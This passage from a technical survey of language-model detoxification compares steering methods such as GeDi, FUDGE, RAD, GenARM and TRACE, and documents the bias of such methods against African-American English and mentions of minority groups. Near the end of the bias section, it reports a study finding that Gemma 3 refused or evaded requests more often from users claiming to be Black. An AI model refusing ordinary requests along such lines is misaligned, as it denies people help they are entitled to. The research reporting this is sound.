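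Many systems use a large model to write training pairs and then train a smaller model on those pairs. Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025), in *SynthDetoxM*, made 16,000 pairs this way in German, French, Spanish and Russian. They scored systems by multiplying non-toxicity, similarity and fluency for each sentence and averaging the results. The 3-billion-parameter model mT0-XL, trained on the pairs, scored 0.47 to 0.55 in the three languages tested. The best large model prompted with ten examples scored 0.40 to 0.44, and human rewrites scored 0.71 to 0.73.

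Prompting and training also work together. Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 for a 15-language contest and prompted it with similar examples and a four-step procedure. The examples raised the joint score by 0.081 and the procedure by 0.088. The system came first on automatic metrics, but its developers describe choosing the best of three rewrites by comparing each with a reference, which wouldn't exist for a new comment.

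Detoxifying text remains difficult in Tatar, a Turkic language with little training data. Alimova, Monogov and colleagues (2026), in *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, trained mT0-XL on machine-translated Russian pairs. Their system generates 180 rewrites of each sentence and keeps the one that ranks best for non-toxicity and similarity. The table gives results on the contest's Tatar sentences.

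| System | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.878 | 0.825 |
| Tatoxa | 0.982 | 0.859 | 0.811 | 0.695 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.928 | 0.830 | 0.805 | 0.636 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.804 | 0.895 | 0.820 | 0.604 |
| Deleting listed words | 0.777 | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.579 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.904 | 0.770 | 0.780 | 0.562 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.900 | 0.734 | 0.802 | 0.539 |

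Tatoxa's lead is hard to interpret because the similarity model that ranks its 180 candidates is also used in the evaluation, and the toxicity classifier appears to be shared too. Gusev's experience suggests that people might see a smaller difference. The joint score also favours light editing. Deleting listed words scored higher than two leading chat models because it left the rest of each sentence unchanged, even though the chat models' output was less toxic. On a second set of 701 sentences, Tatoxa's lead over the best chat model shrank to 0.02. All four chat models now have newer versions, so the ranking may be out of date.

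Like ParaGeDi, the later pipeline that Shao and colleagues used to clean training data pairs a rewriting model with a small guide. They prompted a Qwen2.5 model to rewrite each text, and lowered the scores of tokens that were much more likely under a half-billion-parameter model trained on hate speech than under the rewriter.

Before any further training, 54% of ToxiGen prompts led GPT-2 to at least one toxic continuation in 25. Training on texts that a 3-billion-parameter model rewrote with the prompt alone lowered this to 48%, and adding the guide to the rewriting lowered it to 26%. (The paper's abstract gives a starting point of 42%, but that figure matches two rival methods in the results table, not plain GPT-2.) Similarity to the source texts was about 0.85 with or without the guide.

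With a 7-billion-parameter rewriter, the same guide had almost no effect and made the text slightly worse. A larger rewriter probably follows the instruction well enough that the guide has little to correct. Shao and colleagues kept the guide at half a billion parameters throughout, so a larger guide might still help a larger rewriter.

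## What detoxification does to dialect and mentions of minorities

A toxicity guide learns which words to avoid from comments that people have labelled. If annotators mistake a dialect for rudeness, or if a group's name appears mostly in insults, steering will also push the base model away from that dialect or name. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu and colleagues tested GeDi and three other methods for this side effect and found it in all of them.

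The dialect they studied was African-American English, which has its own consistent grammar and, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), more than 30 million speakers. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, gives as examples "She at the library studying" and "I ain't bothering nobody", both of which are polite.

### Perplexity on other people's tweets

Xu and colleagues tested four ways to detoxify the 345-million-parameter GPT-2: GeDi, with the smallest GPT-2 as its guide; PPLM; further training on clean text; and output filtering, which generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic. All four methods used the same training data, a Jigsaw collection of labelled comments called Civil Comments.

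The first test measured how well the detoxified models predicted three sets of existing tweets. One set contained harmless tweets in African-American English. The second contained the same tweets, rewritten by people in White-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans. The third contained 1,000 harmless tweets with a word such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Latina".

With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's steering weight, that ratio rose to almost 400.

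The choice of tweets may have hidden some of the bias. The Perspective API determined which tweets counted as harmless, and it tends to overrate the toxicity of African-American English, so the tweets that passed were probably the ones a biased guide would penalise least. On the other hand, the White-aligned versions were rewrites, which may be tidier than real tweets, so some of the original threefold gap may come from editing.

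### Why a ratio of 400 overstates the harm

When a steered model is scored on a tweet that someone else wrote, it must assign a probability to every word, including words it would avoid in its own text. Suppose steering cuts the probability of a dialect word from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. The model will then almost never produce the word. A larger steering weight might cut the probability to 1 in 10²⁰. Readers wouldn't notice this second cut in the model's output, but it would multiply the perplexity of a 20-token tweet containing the word by about five.

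The penalty on each token grows roughly in proportion to ω, and perplexity is exponential in the average penalty. The ratio can therefore keep growing exponentially long after the output has stopped changing. The ratio shows that the guide penalises the African-American versions more than the White-aligned versions of the same messages, but it doesn't measure how much worse the generated text becomes.

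Perplexity can also fail to reveal harm, as *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) proved for output filtering. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most −ln(ε)/n. For example, if a filter accepts only one in a hundred passages about a certain group, perplexity on a 50-token passage rises by at most 10%, even though the group nearly disappears from the model's output.

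### What readers preferred

Xu and colleagues also ran a human evaluation, using the first half of each of 50 tweets per dialect as a prompt and generating 30 more tokens. Three crowd workers compared each detoxified continuation with one from plain GPT-2 and chose which was less toxic, more fluent, more topical, and closer in style to the prompt.

All four detoxification methods reduced toxicity, but more than 80% of annotators found GeDi less topical than plain GPT-2. They preferred GeDi for topicality only half as often on prompts in African-American English as on prompts in White-aligned English. GPT-2's own weakness in the dialect doesn't explain this difference, because plain GPT-2 continued the same prompts.

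One prompt describes confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued the White-aligned version with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the African-American version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

The size of the effect is uncertain. If each prompt tested only one randomly chosen method, GeDi's result for each dialect is based on about a dozen prompts. The prompts were also short, and GeDi steers most strongly near the beginning of a text. Still, text quality was lower on African-American prompts for every method and on every measure.

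Xu and colleagues warn that speakers of the dialect may have to switch to White-aligned English to get useful output. They also mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### From a label to a missing word

Xu and colleagues trace the bias to two faults in the training data. One is that annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its probable dialect. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic, while the annotators' race made no difference.

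The other fault is in which comments the data includes. Much online abuse targets minorities, so the names of these groups appear more often in toxic comments than in clean ones. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, 85% of the sentences with a neutral word for a minority were labeled as hate speech.

An invented group, the Velari, can show how these faults affect the output. Suppose the guide trains on a million words of toxic comments and a million words of clean ones. With perfect labels, "Velari" would appear 240 times in the toxic comments, mostly in attacks on the group, and 160 times in the clean ones. But annotators mislabel 60 harmless mentions as toxic, so the counts become 300 and 100.

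The guide learns that "Velari" is three times as likely after the anti-control code as after the control code, a log-likelihood ratio of −1.1. Unlike those of "cinematic" in the film-review guide, its two likelihoods don't cancel in Bayes' rule, so the word counts as evidence of toxicity. The table shows how far its odds fall relative to a neutral word when ω = 30 and the earlier text is neutral.

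| Position of the word | Odds fall by a factor of, with perfect labels | Odds fall by a factor of, with the annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.1 billion |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 40 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

If the base model would have written "Velari" at the tenth position once in 50 times, the steered model writes it about once in 270. The filter can also remove the word completely, even at the fortieth position.

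A dialect affects many words, including those in the prompt. If the prompt counts towards GeDi's running total, each dialect marker in it adds to the evidence that the text is toxic, which makes GeDi steer somewhat harder. With a prompt in African-American English, GeDi would then both steer harder and penalize the words that suit the prompt's style. This could explain the greater loss of topicality, but Xu and colleagues didn't test it.

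The researchers also did not retrain the guide on corrected labels, which would have been the most direct test of their explanation. They base it on what earlier studies found in such data and on the same bias appearing in four quite different methods that learned from the same comments. They expect a similar problem with sentiment, since a guide trained on data biased against some racial groups could change which groups a model writes about.

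### Domain shift, and a test with filtered training data

Some of the damage arises because the guide learned from comments while the test used tweets. This mismatch helps explain why predictions got worse even for harmless White-aligned English. It could hurt African-American tweets more, because they may differ from the comments more than White-aligned tweets do.

PPLM's perplexity rose about twice as much on tweets containing words for minorities as on White-aligned tweets. Both sets came from Twitter, so domain shift can't easily explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two sets weren't matched for subject.

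Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, found similar biases without using GeDi. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web pages after removing those with high Perspective scores. The strictest filter kept 22% of the pages. It reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a non-toxic prompt was toxic from 44% to 17%. It also increased the model's loss on tweets, more for African-American English than for White-aligned English.

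Filtering created new gaps as well as widening old ones. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but the filtered models did worse on sentences about women than on those about men. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. A model's existing weaknesses therefore don't reliably predict which groups detoxification will affect most.

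Toxicity scores were a misleading measure of these changes. Among the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human annotators found that most of the highest-scoring outputs after strong detoxification were harmless. When tweets served as prompts, the API flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the African-American prompts and 14% of the White-aligned ones. People who read 100 continuations for each dialect gave average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference too small to be meaningful.

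In Jigsaw's own early tests, even "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, so lowering the score further could mean removing harmless text about gay people. The Perspective API also both filtered the training data and graded the results. Hartmann and colleagues criticise this kind of circular evaluation in their 2026 review of the API.

### Better labels and debiased classifiers

*Annotators with Attitudes* suggests recruiting annotators who speak African-American English, or making sure that other annotators know its features aren't toxic. This costs more and fixes only one of the two faults. In the invented example, "Velari" is still 1.5 times as common in toxic comments as in clean ones, even with perfect labels. A developer could remove the rest of the imbalance by adding 80 harmless mentions to the clean comments.

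Developers can also try to train an unbiased classifier on biased labels. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) describes an adversarial method that trains a classifier to detect abuse while reducing the information about dialect in its representations. The method lowered the false-positive rate on African-American English by only 2.2 to 3.2 percent, although earlier work had found rates as high as 46%. Xu and colleagues also considered the best debiasing methods of the time far from perfect.

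These methods need a way to recognise the dialect. Many studies use a model, described in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), that learned from 60 million tweets, with their locations as clues to dialect. The model is unreliable on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to check texts it had picked out, and the speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Debiasing based on the model's output may therefore partly correct for something other than dialect.

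People also disagree about what an unbiased model should write. Some speakers of African-American English use reclaimed slurs among themselves. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model can't safely use such words because it has no identity, though they accept that some applications may need them. On that view, GeDi is right to suppress the slur that appears in the African-American version of the prompt about the disrespectful man. But it should still be able to continue the story, which would be easier with a guide that separated the slur from the surrounding dialect.

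### The bias in 2025 and 2026

Newer tests of toxicity classifiers still find the same problems. Ghimire tested toxic-bert, which was trained on the same Jigsaw comments as GeDi's original toxicity guide. It gave 10,000 tweets in African-American English an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for 10,000 in standard American English. Ghimire assumed all the tweets were harmless and didn't match the two sets for content, so real differences in content may explain part of the gap.

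Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 audit of five commercial moderation services avoided this problem by changing only the identity word in a sentence. Words for LGBTQ people raised the hate speech scores in every service, while words for Latino and Asian people had little effect. OpenAI's service appeared least biased overall. In a separate test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them toxic and half harmless.

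Better models haven't solved the underlying problem. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a vendor in the field, tested five open systems, including two current moderation models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones. This evidence is about languages, though, so we can infer little from it about African-American English in particular.

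Chat models may pick up a similar bias during training, when developers often use a reward model to score possible answers, much as a guide scores possible words. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models and found them 4 percentage points less accurate, on average, when software had translated the texts into African-American English. The models also favoured standard English answers to prompts in the dialect.

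Results were mixed on human-written text, most of it from the tweet collection that Xu and colleagues used. Nine reward models gave significantly higher scores to the African-American versions, and six gave higher scores to the standard ones. The bias against machine-translated text may therefore partly reflect awkward translations. But the tweets were scored without prompts, whereas reward models normally score responses to prompts.

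The bias can enter even earlier, when developers choose pretraining data. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters used for this and found that most were more likely to keep mainstream English than African-American English. In one collection they studied, African-American English made up only 0.007% of documents.

A user's stated identity can also affect the answer. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a request when the user claimed to be Black than when they claimed to be white. Most of these refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and few cited a policy.

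None of these studies steers a current model away from toxicity and then tests it on dialect, so how much harm GeDi would do to such a model is unknown. But current models still show the gap that Xu and colleagues measured before steering. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters had perplexities 2.4 to 5.1 times as high on African-American English as on standard English. For GPT-2 the ratio was about three. The comparison is rough because Google's Gemini wrote the standard versions, and its prose may be unusually predictable to language models.

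To reduce the bias, the same study steered the models by adding a vector pointing from standard English towards African-American English to their hidden states. Given an opening in the dialect and a choice of two continuations, the unsteered models picked the one in the dialect 30% to 44% of the time. With steering, they picked it 50% to 66% of the time, and three native speakers usually judged the steered text more natural.

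## Later guides: predicting how the text will end, and steering newer models

Exact steering requires the probability that the text will be in the wanted class once the base model has finished it. GeDi's guide can only estimate this from its own training texts. Better labels would make the guide fairer to dialects and minorities, but they wouldn't remove this limitation. Several later methods try to predict the ending better, and one of them learns from human preferences instead of class labels. Researchers have also tried small guides on models much newer than GPT-2.

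### A harmless word that leads to an insult

Suppose a base model is continuing "My neighbour is a", and the next word is either "real" or "retired". After "real", the model writes an insult 70% of the time and "gem" 30% of the time. After "retired", it writes an insult 5% of the time and "teacher" 95% of the time. A classifier gives a finished text a 10% chance of being clean if it contains an insult, and a 90% chance if it doesn't.

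Neither "real" nor "retired" is rude, so a guide that scores only the text so far treats them alike. A guide that looks ahead averages the classifier's result over the possible endings. For "real" the average is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, and for "retired" it is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86.

| Next word | Base model | Chance of a clean ending | Steered by the text so far | Steered by the ending |
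|---|---|---|---|---|
| real | 60% | 0.34 | 60% | 37% |
| retired | 40% | 0.86 | 40% | 63% |

Both guides steer the last word the same way, because it completes the text. Even so, about 13% of texts end in an insult with the first guide and 8% with the second, compared with 44% without steering. Texts steered by the first guide more often reach a point where an insult is the most likely next word. Avoiding the insult there takes stronger steering, which can push the base model towards words that don't fit.

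GeDi falls between these two guides. Its guide learns from whole comments, so if "a real" often comes before an insult in toxic comments, "real" will get a lower class probability. But that probability reflects how the commenters continued the phrase, and the base model may continue it differently.

### FUDGE: labelling beginnings by their endings

Yang and Klein trained a classifier to predict the ending directly. FUDGE takes a labelled text, cuts it off after every token, and gives each of these beginnings the label of the whole text. A review that opens with "I expected to hate it" and ends in praise therefore teaches the classifier that this opening can lead to a positive text. If B is the classifier's estimate that the finished text will have attribute a, then

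steered probability of v ∝ P(v | text) × B(a | text, v)

This is GeDi's formula with a steering weight of 1 and a different class probability. For two of their three tasks, Yang and Klein trained the classifiers on texts drawn from 10 million samples generated by GPT-2. GPT-2 was also the base model, so the classifiers learned how its texts tend to continue. For the third task, making translations more formal, they used labelled human writing, which brings back some of GeDi's mismatch. The average formality score in that task rose only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.51, with no loss of translation quality.

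The clearest test of looking ahead was completing couplets. Each system received the first line of the closing couplet from one of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write a second line that kept the metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. FUDGE used a separate small classifier for each requirement and added up their log-probabilities. In one example, the first line ended in "fear". Seven syllables into the second line, FUDGE could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable, as the metre required.

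FUDGE met all three requirements in 44% of couplets. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task did so in 21%, and PPLM and plain GPT-2 never did. The constraint was demanding, and FUDGE's text had a perplexity of 71, compared with 44 for plain GPT-2.

To control topics, Yang and Klein trained a classifier to predict whether a given word would appear later in the text. They compared FUDGE with a simpler system that raised the probability of a list of topic words at every step. Human judges found 75% of FUDGE's texts on topic, compared with 49% of the simpler system's. They rated FUDGE's fluency at 4.21 out of 5 and the simpler system's at 2.50. The simpler system often repeated the listed words, while FUDGE could use unlisted words that lead easily to listed ones, such as "mysterious ship" before "Earth" in a text about space.

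FUDGE was also fast because its classifiers were small. It generated 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours. These results support predicting how a text will end, but Yang and Klein didn't test GeDi, so the results don't show how much this approach would improve on GeDi's guide.

### Reward-augmented decoding

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, use the smallest GPT-2 as a guide and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, the reward. For detoxification they trained it on 2 million comments that people had rated for toxicity. Like FUDGE, the method (RAD for short) compares the guide's prediction after every token with the label of the whole text. It gives later predictions more weight:

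L = [1 × (r₁ − r̂)² + 2 × (r₂ − r̂)² + … + l × (r_l − r̂)²] / (1 + 2 + … + l)

Here l is the number of tokens, r̂ is the label and r_t is the prediction after token t. In a four-token text, the errors have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Giving later errors more weight makes sense because the guide has seen more of the text by then.

During decoding, the guide gives a reward ρ between 0 and 1 to each of the base model's k most likely tokens, and

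steered probability of v ∝ P(v | text) × e^(β × ρ(v))

The setting β works like a steering weight, but it acts on the differences between rewards instead of their ratios. At β = 20, a candidate with a reward of 0.5 gains a factor of 7.4 over one with 0.4. A candidate with a reward of 0.01 gains a factor of only 1.2 over one with 0.001, whereas under FUDGE it would gain a factor of 10. RAD therefore barely distinguishes between bad candidates, and no candidate can gain more than a factor of e^β over another.

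RAD runs its guide once per candidate token, which GeDi avoids by running its guide once per class. RAD's guide reads from left to right, so it can store its work on the earlier text and process only the new token for each candidate. With k = 20, Deng and Raffel estimate that RAD needs 3.4 times the computation of plain GPT-2 Large, compared with 1.9 times for GeDi. For the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model, the estimates are 1.03 and 1.01 times the computation of the base model alone, so the difference between the two methods hardly matters at that size.

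Deng and Raffel rescored the text from GeDi and DExperts with the 2023 version of the Perspective API, so the toxicity figures below are comparable. Each figure is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic, based on the same 10,000 harmless prompts as the DExperts comparison.

| System | Chance of a toxic sample |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.257 |
| GeDi | 0.055 |
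| DExperts | 0.021 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 50 | 0.014 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 100 | 0.005 |

RAD's lead in fluency is less well established than its lead in reducing toxicity, because the perplexities are harder to compare. The RAD paper lists 13.7 for RAD at β = 100, 60.0 for GeDi and 32.4 for DExperts. The GeDi and DExperts figures are from 2021, but the paper lists 11.3 for unsteered GPT-2, compared with 25.5 in 2021, so the measurements must differ in some way. RAD also samples from only 20 tokens, which makes text more predictable with or without a guide.

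### GenARM: a reward for every token

Developers of chat models often have no class labels, only pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which one people preferred. A conventional reward model learns from such pairs to score complete answers, so its scores for unfinished ones are unreliable. A decoder can instead finish the answer for each candidate token and score the results, but one such method took 131 seconds to generate 128 tokens.

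Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, use a language model, π, as the reward model. The reward for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities that π gives its tokens. Training raises this sum for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one:

L = −log σ(b × [log π(preferred answer | prompt) − log π(rejected answer | prompt)])

where b is a constant. Every token now has its own reward, log π(v | text), and the decoding formula is

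steered probability of v ∝ P(v | text) × π(v | text)^(1/β)

Late in a text, GeDi multiplies the base model's probability by roughly a power of the ratio G(v | text, c) / G(v | text, c̄). GenARM uses only the equivalent of the numerator, so it needs one guide pass instead of GeDi's two, but it doesn't cancel the guide's general preference for common words.

Suppose π is a copy of the base model, not yet trained on preferences. With β = 1, the product is P(v | text)², which makes likely words more likely, as halving the sampling temperature would. A GeDi guide whose predictions were the same under both codes would leave the base model's probabilities unchanged. In GenARM, what the two answers share cancels during training but not during decoding, so some of the improvement in its text could come from this sharpening.

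Xu and colleagues prove that any reward for complete answers can take this form, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt and so doesn't affect the choice of answer. The token-by-token formula is still approximate, because GenARM leaves out a factor that an exact formula would include for how well each candidate token's likely continuations would score. Training may partly compensate by lowering the reward of tokens that often lead to rejected answers.

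In tests by Xu and colleagues, GenARM did about as well as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the base model itself on the same kind of preference pairs. The base model was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA already trained to imitate preferred answers. On 300 prompts, GPT-4 as judge chose GenARM's answer 48% of the time and DPO's 45%, with the rest tied. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens.

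Users can combine several reward models by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to its own exponent. When asked how to post a tweet that looks as if the president wrote it, a model trained only for helpfulness gave instructions. GenARM, with equal weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, advised against it and suggested a parody account. This approach needs a separate reward model for each objective, whereas *PARM* (2025) trains one model for all of them. *UniARM* (2026) describes PARM as mixing parts of that model's parameters according to the user's priorities.

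### TRACE and LTLA: averaging over every possible ending

All these guides are trained to predict how the text will end. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) instead calculates the prediction, using a much simpler model of the base model's writing, called a hidden Markov model (HMM). GPT-2 has far too many possible endings to add up all their probabilities, but an HMM makes the sum manageable. At each position, the HMM is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and that state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state.

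Weng and colleagues sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2 Large and fitted an HMM with 4,096 states to them, which took about 20 hours on one GPU. They need to do this only once per base model. For each attribute, they then train a simple classifier that gives every token x a weight w(x) between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies the weights of a text's tokens to estimate the probability that the text is clean.

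Let E_t(z) be the expected product of the weights still to come if the HMM is in state z at position t. It equals 1 at the end of the text, and working backwards from there,

E_t(z) = Σ_z′ p(z′ | z) × [Σₓ p(x | z′) × w(x)] × E_t₊₁(z′)

Suppose the HMM has a "quarrel" state, in which one token in ten is an insult, and a "small talk" state, in which one in a hundred is. If insults have a weight of 0.1 and all other tokens a weight of 1, the average weight per token is 0.91 in the quarrel state and 0.991 in the small talk state. If the HMM stays in the same state for 20 more tokens, the expected product of their weights is 0.91²⁰ ≈ 0.15 for quarrel and 0.991²⁰ ≈ 0.83 for small talk. A harmless word that raises the chance of the quarrel state from 20% to 80% therefore lowers the chance of a clean ending from 0.70 to 0.29.

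TRACE calculates the table of E values before it generates any text. For each new token, it updates the probabilities of the hidden states and multiplies the base model's probabilities by the HMM's estimate of the probability that the text will end cleanly. This adds about 10% to the generation time. Training a classifier for a new attribute takes up to ten seconds, compared with five hours for a GeDi guide.

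TRACE's classifier is crude, since a product of word weights can't distinguish "kill time" from a threat. Its cross-entropy error in matching toxicity scores was 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. Weng and colleagues conclude that calculating the ending exactly makes up for this, because TRACE did better than GeDi and FUDGE. However, that comparison uses GeDi's 2021 scores, which are on an older scale. TRACE also had better-suited training data, because its classifier learned from GPT-2 Large's own continuations, scored by the Perspective API, which also graded the results.

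The comparison with DPO is more reliable because Weng and colleagues ran both methods themselves. The last column measures variety as the number of different word pairs relative to the length of the text.

| Base model and method | Chance of a toxic sample | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 Large, DPO | 0.026 | 21.59 | 0.76 |
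| GPT-2 Large, TRACE | 0.026 | 27.51 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2B, unsteered | 0.23 | 15.75 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2B, DPO | 0.06 | 14.39 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2B, TRACE | 0.02 | 17.68 | 0.86 |

TRACE removed at least as much toxicity as DPO and kept the variety of the original model's text. DPO had lower perplexity partly because its text was more repetitive, but GPT-4o mini also rated DPO's Gemma text slightly more fluent, at 3.94 out of 5 compared with 3.72 for TRACE.

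TRACE also combined two attributes with little interference, which had been difficult with GeDi's guides. Steering GPT-2 Large towards political, non-toxic text gave almost the same toxicity as steering for non-toxicity alone, and almost the same political content as steering for politics alone. This pair was easier to combine than politeness and anger, because the two attributes weren't strongly opposed in the test data.

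TRACE isn't an exact application of Bayes' rule either. Before training the classifier, Weng and colleagues rescaled the toxicity scores so that a text with a 20% chance of being clean counted as having a 0.002% chance. An optional second rescaling during decoding works much like a steering weight. It lowered the chance of a toxic sample on GPT-2 Large from 0.026 to 0.016 and raised perplexity from 27.5 to 29.8.

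The HMM's predictions also depend too little on context. After "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one", it predicts almost the same next words, although "season" fits only the first. Yidou-Weng and colleagues, from the same group, tried to fix this with LTLA ("Learning to Look Ahead"). LTLA still uses an HMM to predict the future text, but it sets the probabilities of the current hidden states from the base model's internal representation of the text, using one extra layer. Because the base model has already computed that representation, LTLA adds only 14% to the generation time. It lowered the HMM's perplexity on continuations by about 10% to 15%.

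| System | Average score of most toxic sample | Chance of a toxic sample | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 |
| TRACE, with the second rescaling | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.81 |

The first two rows match the TRACE paper exactly, so Yidou-Weng and colleagues appear to have reused those figures and run new measurements only for LTLA. The better HMM made no clear difference to toxicity, because the gap between 0.016 and 0.015 amounts to about ten of the 10,000 prompts and could easily be chance.

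It helped more with CommonGen, a test in which each sentence must include a given set of words. Both kinds of HMM always included the required words, but LTLA's sentences were closer to human ones, with a BLEU-4 score of 0.321 against 0.290. LTLA also stayed effective in long texts, where GeDi's weighting fades. In continuations of 1,000 tokens, it lowered the average worst-case toxicity score from 0.369 to 0.156 without raising perplexity.

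### Small guides on larger models

Deng and Raffel used their GPT-2 guide to steer LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. At β = 100, the chance of a toxic sample fell from 0.212 to 0.072 for the smallest model and from 0.215 to 0.081 for the largest. With GPT-2 Large as the base model, the same guide and settings had lowered it to 0.005. Deng and Raffel suspect that the guide worked less well on LLaMA because LLaMA's tokenizer splits words differently, and they recommend a guide from the same family as the base model.

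These LLaMA models hadn't learned to follow instructions. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, tried to supply that ability through steering. The paper has the same first author as *DExperts* and uses the same formula with α = 1. The expert is the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and the anti-expert is the same model without chat training. Proxy-tuning adds the difference between them, which represents the effect of chat training, to a larger Llama 2 model that hasn't had any.

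| Llama 2 model | Win rate on open-ended instructions | Accuracy on maths problems | Toxic outputs on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat, used as the expert | 82.5% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| 70B, unsteered | 3.7% | 9.6% | 67.4% |
| 70B, steered | 88.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| 70B chat | 90.4% | 51.8% | 0.0% |

Steering closed 88% of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter model and its chat version, averaged over five measures, but results varied widely between tasks. On maths problems, it closed only about half the gap. On ToxiGen, it removed all the toxicity, but the small chat model also did this by itself. Judging by their sizes, the two extra models add about 20% to the computation.

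A guide can also limit what the larger model contributes. When Liu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter coding model to steer the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the pair solved 65.7% of one set of programming problems, less than the 68.9% the coding model solved alone.

GenARM's largest test used Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which had been trained to follow instructions using example answers but not preferences. Xu and colleagues steered all three with one 7-billion-parameter reward model and compared the results with versions trained with DPO. GenARM beat DPO at the smallest size and nearly matched it at 13 billion parameters. At 70 billion, it recovered a little over 70% of DPO's improvement. A small guide can therefore provide most of the benefit of preference training without further training of the large model, but it falls further behind DPO as the base model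 grows.

*Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests a steering method, SASA, on models including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct, which had already been through preference training. SASA uses the model's own internal representations instead of a separate guide. It runs labelled toxic and clean texts through the model and finds a boundary between the two groups in those representations. During generation, it favours tokens that move the text further onto the clean side. Ko and colleagues report that SASA made the models' text less toxic, including Llama 3.1 Instruct's. On difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, SASA's toxicity score was 0.426, compared with 0.481 for RAD at a similar perplexity.

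SASA's effectiveness seems to depend on the sampling temperature. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, tested it at a temperature of 0.1, where the base model nearly always picks its most likely token. With GPT-2 Large, SASA reduced the share of difficult prompts that led to toxic text only from 64% to 62%. They explain that SASA's adjustments are too small to outweigh the model's strong bias toward that token.

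Yidou-Weng and colleagues ran the most direct test of adding a guide to a prompt. They had Qwen2-VL, an instruction-tuned model with 2 billion parameters, describe images from a collection of hateful memes. The average worst-case toxicity of its captions was 0.249. Asking it to avoid toxic language lowered this to 0.224, and adding LTLA to that request lowered it to 0.188. The captions also became less predictable, with perplexity rising from 2.46 with the request alone to 3.56 with both. The guide did improve on the prompt, but this was a small model that didn't respond much to the request.

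TRACE's advantage over prompting is less convincing. Weng and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large to write like 76 characters, using about 300 question-and-answer pairs for each. For most characters, TRACE scored higher than prompting the model to play the role. But GPT-2 was never trained to follow instructions, and the same classifier both steered the output and scored it. When Gemma 2B, steered to write like Thor, was asked about freedom, it used the right vocabulary, mentioning Loki and Odin, but didn't speak in Thor's voice.

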